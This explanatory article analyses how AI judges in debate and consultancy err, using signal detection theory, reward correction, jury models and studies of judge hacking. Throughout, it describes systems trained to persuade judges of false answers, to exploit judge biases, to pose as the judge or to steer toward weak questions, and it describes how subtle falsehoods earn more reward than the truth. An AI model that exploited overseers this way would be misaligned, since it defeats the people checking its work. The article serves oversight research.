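The judge tells true answers from false ones equally well for leases and programs, but it accepts answers about leases too readily and is too doubtful of claims about bugs. A stricter threshold for leases would help. At c = 0, the judge would accept 78% of the correct answers and 22% of the incorrect ones. The judge has the same bias toward accepting answers about statistical tests, but no threshold would raise accuracy much above 60% there because true and false answers seem so similar to it. That class needs better evidence or a better judge. A system could also easily earn reward by giving false answers about statistical tests, since judges accept them as often as true claims about bugs.

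The theory changes how we interpret some earlier results. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant to persuade, their judge's accuracy stayed at 68% while false acceptances rose from about 18% to 32%. The consultant had made the judge more trusting (c fell from 0.41 to 0) but had hardly changed how well the judge could tell true answers from false ones (d′ fell from 1.0 to 0.9).

Unlike in consultancy, the judge of a debate between two fixed answers cannot lean towards accepting, only towards one speaker or label. The judge also has two impressions to compare, so the theory predicts higher accuracy than in consultancy even if discrimination is no better. Michael and colleagues' judges accepted about 88% of honest human consultants and 40% of dishonest ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. A judge with that d′ who heard both cases and picked the stronger should be right about 84% of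 the time, which matches the accuracy of judges in human debates. The samples were small, and the calculation assumes that the two impressions are independent, but the result fits Arnesen and colleagues' finding that most of the gain from debate comes from hearing both cases, not from the rebuttals.

Newer studies have applied signal detection theory directly. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a theme. Those who saw an AI system's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people working alone did (c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower). Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed to say it was.

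*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall in accuracy that came entirely from leaning. Five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The overseers could always see the reviews that exposed the error. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it, the overseers still caught almost every error, but their accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%. With acceptance as the positive verdict, as above, c rose from 0.94 to about 1.6. (The paper counts rejection as positive, so its signs are reversed.) Three of the five models accounted for nearly all of the change. A more capable overseer would be the wrong remedy, because the overseers could already see the errors.

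The theory can also show when a defence only makes a system more reluctant. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about misinformation, the share of harmful requests it carried out fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. By the formulas above, c rose from −0.34 to +0.76, while d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4.

These numbers depend on the assumption that both bell curves have the same width. If impressions of false answers vary more than impressions of true ones, a change in leaning can look like a change in discrimination. Researchers can check the assumption by collecting confidence ratings, which show how the two acceptance rates would change together as the threshold moved. Varying an AI judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, may not move the threshold alone. *LLMs as Signal Detectors*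 (Cacioli, 2026) found in 168,000 trials with three models that temperature changed discrimination as well as leaning.

Some researchers would like to use signal detection theory inside a debate by having the judge rate the truth of each subclaim and give a confidence level before choosing a winner. These ratings would give d′, which measures how well the judge tells true subclaims from false ones, and meta-d′, which measures how well the judge's confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. A judge with a good d′ and a poor meta-d′ can often tell truth from falsehood but doesn't reliably know when to trust that judgement. The ratings would also show which subclaims misled the judge. But scoring them requires knowing whether each subclaim is true, and the subclaims are not a fair sample because the debaters choose them. The ratings would also miss paltering, in which a debater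 misleads the judge using only true subclaims.

### Scoring how much a protocol rewards the truth

An overseer who plans to train a system needs to know how much more reward the system would get by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures this with the agent score difference. The system argues for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, and each time the judge assigns a probability to the answer the system defended. The score difference is the logarithm of the probability for the true answer minus the logarithm of the probability for the false one. If those probabilities are 80% and 60%, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29.

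A judge who always believes a mostly truthful system is usually right, so accuracy doesn't reveal that the judge would also believe a lie. The score difference does, because it is zero when the system would earn the same reward for lying.

For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors and can't become infinite. By their formula, this version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

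| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Letting the judge question the speaker removed most of the reward for honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction makes the judge easier to manipulate. They also told consultants, but not the other speakers, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, which may have contributed to the result. The test used only 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini.

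An average score difference can hide a class of questions on which the judge does badly, just as average accuracy can. Suppose the gap is 70 points on nine-tenths of questions, but on the rest the judge gives the true answer 60% and the false one 90%. The average score difference is then 1.2, close to the figure for the judge alone, yet on one question in ten the system gets a higher score by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst score differences. The worst single question would be unreliable, because one of 100 noisy results will look bad by chance. Finding the worst class with half of the questions and measuring it again with the other half would be safer.

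### Solutions with known flaws

To measure errors by class, researchers need answers they know are false, ideally with a record of where each one goes wrong. *FindTheFlaws* provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban. In some, a model added an error to a correct solution and people checked or rewrote the result. For a set of difficult science questions, experts tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool someone with internet access. The medical exam answers contain mistakes that GPT-4 made by itself.

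Recchia and colleagues also tested human experts. The last two columns below come from applying the formulas above to their results.

| Material | Correct material accepted | Flawed material accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 92% | 56% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 96% | 18% | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | 92% | 10% | 2.6 | −0.1 |
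| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 99% | 13% | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Programs | 99% | 2% | 4.4 | −0.2 |

Law and surgery nearly fit the pattern of equal discrimination and different leaning. But the surgical sample had only 39 flawed sentences, and its verdicts came from a majority of three clinicians instead of one expert, so the difference may not be real. More strikingly, a practising clinician accepted more than half of GPT-4's wrong answers to medical exam questions, although most of the questions were unusually hard for GPT-4.

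The annotations also show whether a judge who rejects an answer has found the actual error. On the medical questions, the clinician's criticism matched the recorded error for only 34% of the flawed answers. On the science questions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as the best models did, but it was much worse at naming the error. A judge who rejects answers for the wrong reasons may do well on a test but fail on answers with different kinds of flaws.

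Flaws that experts or models plant may differ from those a system would learn to use during training. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using adversarially trained systems to produce future examples.

### When nobody knows the answer

Irving's protocol for handling systematic errors assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could test that assumption by experiment, since many important questions have no known answers. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system still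 makes useful progress, but the judges' real error rate may be higher.

Expert review is slow and may not be accurate enough. The clinicians who checked the medical answers for *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. At that pace, two clinicians who each reviewed 97 cases in each of two classes would need a combined total of almost 190 hours. The *FindTheFlaws* clinicians' answers agreed with the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. The key may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed, since choosing questions that GPT-4 had supposedly got wrong also selects for mistakes in the key.

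Experts' errors can make the judge look worse or better than it is. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of a class and the experts are wrong on 15%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge and the experts will disagree on 22% of the cases, so the judge's error rate will look more than twice as high as it is. If the experts make all of the judge's mistakes and a few others, they will disagree with the judge on only 5%. The comparison would not detect a misconception that the judge shares with the whole profession.

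Researchers can instead plant questions with known answers among the real ones. This is cheap and gives them as many cases per class as they need, but planted flaws are usually much more common than real ones. In airport baggage checks and cancer screening, fewer than 1% of cases contain what the screener is looking for, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. A judge who sees flaws in half of the test cases may therefore be more alert than the same judge at work. Even being told how common errors are can matter. One of the clinicians agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of questions before learning that it had done badly on the set, and on 58% afterwards. (The other clinicians, as a group, did not change.)

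Planting flaws can also train the judge. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding trials with known targets, and telling people afterwards whether they were right, reduced misses. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the added trials. Judges who get feedback on planted arithmetic errors may likewise get better at finding those while still missing faulty assumptions. The test would then overstate how safe the judges are.

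A third source of answers is outcomes the judge has not seen. Researchers can ask about the result of a trial that has not finished, or give judges only what was known before some past event and ask them to predict it. Nobody has to invent flaws, so there are no planted questions for the judge to recognise. But only some kinds of question ever get a definite answer. A forecast can also be well reasoned and still turn out wrong, so researchers need many forecasts to tell a bad judge from an unlucky one.

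Researchers can measure how trusting judges are without an answer key, but they need one to tell whether judges favour the truth. Suppose each question has two possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and consultants argue for both before separate judges. If judges accept 65% of these cases overall, their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers must add up to 130%. The rate for correct answers cannot exceed 100%, so judges must accept at least 30% of the incorrect ones. If enough judges hear both sides of a single question, switching which answer is marked correct leaves c unchanged but reverses the sign of d′.

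### When nobody knows the weak class

Random sampling is a poor way to find a class of questions that nobody has thought of. If the class makes up 1% of questions, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it entirely, and researchers would need to sample about 9,700 questions to collect 97 cases. Trained debaters may steer towards such questions, so researchers can instead sample from the questions that reach the judge at the end of trained debates.

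Statistical forecasting can extract more information from an ordinary sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful output, then use the worst results to predict how bad the worst of many future queries will be. The same approach could apply to judges. If 0.1% of questions have a false answer that the judge accepts more than 90% of the time, there is about a 63% chance that 1,000 new questions will include at least one such question. In the 2026 paper, forecasts from 30% of 7,725 queries were reliable for the remaining 70%. But the method assumes that future queries resemble the sample, and a system that looks for the judge's weaknesses would break that assumption.

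The alternative is to look for the judge's weaknesses first, and *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. A strong model rewrites wrong answers to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. When the judge accepts one of these answers, it has to explain its verdict, and then explain its reasoning further. The strong model checks these explanations for signs of other biases, and tests each candidate on a separate set of questions. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models, including a preference for novel information. Exploiting them raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The increase was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, even though the judges' error rates had started lowest there.

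That average is probably too high because Lai and colleagues kept every candidate that raised the error rate at all, then averaged the increases on the same questions they had used to choose the candidates. Some of the biases may be noise. A candidate class from a search like this should go through the full procedure on fresh questions before anyone relies on it.

Training can search for an overseer's errors more thoroughly than prompting can. In *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward*, a model gave clues in a word game, and a simulated overseer estimated how many words a partner would guess correctly. One overseer checked only two of the four words that the clue had to avoid. Ordinary training revealed this weakness, since the overseer gave the model an average score of 4.22 when the true score was 2.78, but it did not show how far a model could exploit it. When the researchers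 also rewarded the model for fooling the overseer, the true score fell to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate was still 4.00.

A critic that pointed out dangerous words fully compensated for this overseer's carelessness. It did not help another overseer that looked at every word but underestimated how dangerous some of them were. Debates between people showed a similar pattern, in that an opponent seemed better at supplying missing evidence than at correcting false intuitions.

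Even if a search finds nothing, the class may still exist, because a stronger system or a longer search might find it. Searches also normally need questions with known answers, because researchers can't reward a system for deceiving the judge unless they can tell when it has. Without an answer key, they could train two consultants to convince separate judges of opposite answers to the same question. If both succeed, at least one judge has accepted a false answer, even if nobody can tell which.

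## How to correct for it, and where correction fails

Once researchers know how often a judge errs on each class of answers, they can correct the results without changing the judge. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers about leases and 40% of incorrect ones, and accepts 70% of a new system's answers. If a share π of those answers is correct, then 0.90π + 0.40(1 − π) = 0.70, which gives:

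π = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI judges, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's two acceptance rates as well as in the new results.

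The intervals matter because the formula magnifies errors. For leases, dividing by 0.50 doubles any error in the observed acceptance rate. For the statistical tests in the previous section, the judge accepted 78% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, so the divisor is only 0.18 and an error of 3 percentage points becomes one of about 17.

### Correcting the reward

Training needs a reward for each answer, not an estimate for a whole batch. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to learn from labels that are wrong at known rates, and the same algebra works for rewards. Let *a* be the reward when the judge accepts an answer and *r* the reward when the judge rejects it. To make correct answers earn 1 on average and incorrect ones 0, the two rewards must satisfy:

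- for correct answers, 0.90*a* + 0.10*r* = 1
- for incorrect answers, 0.40*a* + 0.60*r* = 0

The solution is *a* = +1.2 and *r* = −0.8. Within a single class this changes little, since acceptance still earns more than rejection. It makes a difference when a system can choose between classes, as with the three invented ones from the previous section:

| Answer class | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | Reward for acceptance | Reward for rejection |
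|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing else in the lease limits this" | 90% | 40% | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| "This program has a bug" | 60% | 10% | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| "This was the right statistical test" | 78% | 60% | +2.2 | −3.3 |

The corrected rewards stop false answers about statistical tests from earning as much as true claims about bugs. But the corrected rewards for statistical tests vary so much that averaging out the noise on false answers takes about eight times as many examples as it does for leases.

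Cai and colleagues tried this kind of correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), training models on mathematics problems with unreliable automatic checkers. It gave better results than uncorrected training, and a variant that needs only the false rejection rate stayed more stable when errors were frequent.

The correction rewards rejection more than acceptance in a class where the judge accepts false answers more often than true ones. If the judge accepts 60% of true answers and 90% of false ones, the equations give a reward of −0.33 for acceptance and +3 for rejection. Those rewards are right on average for the answers that researchers measured, but the system could also earn the higher reward by writing nonsense that the judge rejects.

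### Stricter thresholds and abstention

A judge can also require stronger evidence for some classes than for others. Suppose the overseer wants 95% of accepted answers to be correct, and 60% of all answers are correct. The judge must then accept correct answers at about 12.7 times the rate of incorrect ones (19 × 0.4 / 0.6). By the signal detection formulas, the judge of leases can meet that target with a threshold that accepts 35% of correct answers and 2.8% of incorrect ones. For statistical tests, where true and false answers look alike to the judge, a threshold strict enough to meet the target would accept only about one in 200,000 correct answers.

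In a class like that, it makes more sense for the judge to abstain. The overseer can then pass the question to a better judge or leave it out of training. An abstention should earn no more than a false answer does on average, or a system with a weak answer would gain by confusing the judge. With the corrected rewards above, an abstention and the average false answer can both earn 0.

The drawback is that the system gets no feedback on this class of questions. If it can pick its own questions, it will learn to avoid the class, which may contain the questions the overseer most needs answered. A softer approach is to give less weight to verdicts in which the judge has little confidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether weighting training signals this way would improve alignment.

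### A heavier burden of proof

An overseer can require better arguments instead of changing the threshold for accepting the same ones. A debater who claims that nothing else in the lease limits clause 14 might have to list every clause that mentions ending the lease early and explain why each one doesn't apply. The opponent then needs to find only one clause that the debater left out or misdescribed. As in Shin's model of persuasion, the burden should fall on whoever is best placed to produce the evidence.

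Kenton and colleagues imposed a burden of this kind in their mathematics experiments. They told the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem or an outside source without a complete proof, because the proposer might cite results that don't exist. The rule also excludes correct solutions that cite real advanced theorems without proving them. And since the judge decides which results count as standard, a proposer could try to evade the rule by making an invented theorem sound elementary.

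Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from courtrooms, where they have made different judges' decisions more consistent. A debate judge might have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. But judges can be consistent without being accurate, and a judge with a mistaken belief could fill in the whole checklist to match it.

### Acceptance only through passed checks

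In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose a protocol in which a person accepts an AI system's claim only after it has passed enough checks, however persuasive the argument for it is.

For each check, the overseer has to justify two numbers in advance. One is *q*, the highest probability that a false claim passes if the person does the check correctly. The other is *c*, the lowest probability that the person does it correctly. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The claim's evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by that maximum. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable probability of false acceptance, and rejects it if it fails any check or time runs out.

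Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the system argues. Guarantees for judges who abstain usually cover only the average error on cases like those already measured. This guarantee covers each false claim separately, so no class of false answers will usually be accepted.

Zhang and colleagues use matrix multiplication as one example. To check whether a large grid of numbers is the product of two others, a person can redo the multiplication, which is tedious. They can also multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less work and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The researchers compared the two methods with the same total effort, aiming for at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections.

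| Method | False acceptances, at most | False rejections, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 8.9% |

Only the random checks meet both targets, but this depends on assumed figures for how mentally demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too.

Few claims can be checked this efficiently. The paper's main example is a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which a person checks by testing requirements picked at random. If one of 20 requirements fails, a random check misses it 95% of the time. It would take 59 random checks to bring false acceptances below 5%, so it would be better to check all 20 requirements once. Extra checks also make a true claim more likely to be rejected. If an honest system and a careful person pass each check 98% of the time,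 a true claim passes all ten of ten checks only 82% of the time.

Answer-dependent error can return through *c*, because the correction requires *c* to be the same whatever the system says. If a person always misreads one kind of evidence, *c* is 0 for that kind, and a pass proves nothing. An overseer who had measured an average *c* of 95% across all checks would still count each of those passes as strong evidence.

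In the paper's experiments, which had no human participants, one AI model checked answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. It rejected most of the wrong answers that another model had deliberately defended. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not for others.

### Experts who may change sides

A weak judge has less to do if the experts can settle the question between them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the premise or step on which they differed, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's on each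 of up to five turns. A much weaker model then read the exchange and answered the question.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

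Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, but a judge who always followed Claude or Kimi would have done slightly better still.

The judges had little influence on the outcome. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. In more than a third of the disputes, both models ended up with the wrong answer, an outcome Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The models' reported confidence was little help in spotting these traps, because it was mostly high whether they were right or wrong.

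Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with better ones. This may be because the better judges could learn something from the conflict that collaboration played down.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason honestly, and they say a dishonest model would defeat either protocol. Their sample also leaves out questions that both models got wrong, where a shared misconception would show up. Disagreement resolution therefore mainly moves the problem from the judge to the experts. The false answers most likely to get through are those the experts find convincing, and the judge no longer provides a separate check.

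### Juries

Adding judges is an old remedy. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, describe the Condorcet jury theorem, by which a larger group of independent judges is more accurate as long as each judge is right at least half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the group less accurate. The majority verdict of three judges who are each right with probability *p* is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 78.4% when *p* is 70% but 35.2% when *p* is 40%.

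| Judges | Ordinary questions | Weak class | All questions, if a tenth are in the weak class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 74.1% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 29.0% | 81.6% |

An overseer who looked only at the last column would keep adding judges, while the class that was already bad got worse.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

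Diversity can help a great deal if the judges have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three judges is right 40% of the time on one class and 85% of the time elsewhere. If they share the weak class, the majority is right about it 35.2% of the time. If each has a different weak class, the other two judges are good at it, and the majority is right 82.5% of the time on each of the three classes.

AI judges often seem to err on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the majority verdict of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges would be expected to reach about 94%. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Differences in difficulty between questions explained no more than about a third of the shortfall. Even when all nine judges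 agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so an overseer can't treat a unanimous verdict as safe.

An overseer who knows how accurate each judge is can do better by weighting the votes than by counting them equally. The best weight for an independent judge's vote is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the judge's probability of being right. This weight is negative for a judge who is right less than half the time, so in a weak class the rule would count that judge's vote for the other side. But the overseer would need to know each judge's accuracy in that class. The judges' own confidence is easier to obtain, and Carro and colleagues found that weighting votes by it worked best for groups of people, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Their homogeneous AI panels did worse, and adding AI judges to people's discussions made no significant difference.

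### Why measured error rates go out of date

All the statistical corrections use error rates from past arguments, but training moves a system towards the false answers that judges accept most often. If error rates vary within a class, as they almost certainly do, the correction will soon use an average that no longer applies.

Suppose the false answers about leases come in two kinds. Four-fifths are clumsy, and the judge accepts them 26% of the time. The rest are subtle, and the judge accepts them 96% of the time. The average is still 40%, so researchers set the rewards at +1.2 and −0.8 as before. The average rewards are then:

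| Answer | Accepted | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 1.00 |
| False and clumsy | 26% | −0.28 |
| False and subtle | 96% | 1.12 |

The correction punishes clumsy falsehoods and pays more for subtle ones than for the truth. Training would make the subtle ones more common.

It would also distort the estimate of how many answers are correct. Suppose that at first 60% of answers are correct, the judge accepts 70%, and Rogan and Gladen's formula correctly gives 60%. After some training, 50% are correct, 25% are clumsy false answers and 25% are subtle ones. The judge now accepts 75.5% of answers, so the formula's estimate rises to 71%, even though the share of correct answers has fallen.

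Researchers who noticed the subtle kind could make it a class of its own. That would fix this example, but some false answers in the new class would still be easier to defend than others, and the system could switch to the easier ones. Thresholds and juries have the same weakness, because a system can search for false answers that meet a higher threshold or that most of the jury gets wrong.

Judge hacking may not take much optimization pressure. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, picking the best of ten ready-made outputs was enough to produce it in certain cases. UK AISI notes that some studies of automated graders have found systematic biases that look different from random noise, and a system can exploit such biases. The usual jury experiments don't test for this kind of exploitation. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study defended statements the researchers had assigned,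 so the results describe average performance. Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial that a protocol also holds up against the worst claims an adversary could reach.

### Measuring again

Researchers can keep the rates reasonably current by sampling the system's answers throughout training.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits OpenAI's 2018 image experiment and compares a frozen judge with one retrained on the arguments it was currently hearing. With the frozen judge, accuracy in consultancy fell as the consultant became more capable, while accuracy in debate held steady. Consultancy and debate were about equally effective when the judge was retrained. The opponent in debate may therefore have done little more than limit how far a system could exploit a fixed judge. Even with the frozen judge, debate was barely better than averaging the judge's verdicts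 over random parts of the image.

But the researchers knew what was in every image. Measuring again assumes that someone can supply correct answers faster than the system changes. The expert review of two classes in the previous section would take nearly 190 hours, so repeating it twenty times during training would take about 3,750. Researchers who measure too rarely could miss the change, since the proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic had learned to pose as the judge within the first third of its training.

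Measuring again is also enough only if errors made in the meantime do no lasting harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on training that continues during deployment, and on a deployment that can tolerate some errors. Tolerating some errors may be reasonable for a system that writes many small programs, but it is less reasonable for one that could cause a catastrophe with a single mistake.

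### Searching for the weak cases first

Developers could instead train an attacker to find false answers that the judge accepts, and then teach the judge to reject them. This assumes that the attacker finds whatever the system being trained would find, which is doubtful if that system is more capable than the attacker or trains for longer. Developers also need to know which answers are false. And a judge who responds to each discovered trick by accepting fewer answers of every kind will accept fewer false answers without getting better at telling them from true ones.

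Debate training rewards a critic for exposing the proposer's current falsehoods. In the 2026 mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, this recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the true answers. The critic has to find the flaw and convince the judge of it, within a word limit that keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge.

### Bounds that hold in the worst case

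A proof that covers every possible argument still holds when a system produces new ones, provided its assumptions are true. Zhang and colleagues assume limits on how often each check fails, and the debate protocols in the theoretical work rely on correct human judgements at the end.

Irving's protocol for UK AISI comes closest to allowing for a weak class, because it tolerates any set of errors that makes up at most a fraction ε of some distribution of questions. How much this helps depends on the distribution. Overseers can always see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they may not know how common each question is in ordinary life. If people err on 1% of ordinary questions but on 60% of those that debaters steer towards, a 1% limit offers no protection in the debate, and an honest debater could hardly construct an argument that survives a 60% error rate.

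### Research that nobody can check

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is a hard case for all three replies. Developers hope to have AI agents do more and more of it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

The agents would ultimately produce an overall assessment of how likely the next system is to be safe. Checking that assessment directly would mean giving a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on tasks like these. If people approve or reject the agents' work, training will leave mainly the mistakes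 that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some may also be mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers won't know to look for them.

Combining results can go wrong even if each one is sound. Suppose ten experiments each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, the risk is at least one in twenty. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and the connections between results are harder to trace when there is a lot of research. Nine correlated AI judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for ten correlated safety experiments.

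In most sciences, later work eventually exposes wrongly accepted claims. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments proved them wrong. In AI oversight, the experiment that exposes a wrongly accepted safety claim could be the system's deployment. So researchers can't measure how often reviewers wrongly accept the claim "this evidence shows that the system is safe", and every correction based on measured error rates needs that number.

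Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Scalable oversight could break the research into parts that people can judge, but Bowkis and colleagues think existing protocols, including debate, lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. Alternatively, developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the agents to apply what they learn to the rest. Developers would have to predict how well this works, because they couldn't measure the agents' performance on the tasks that matter.
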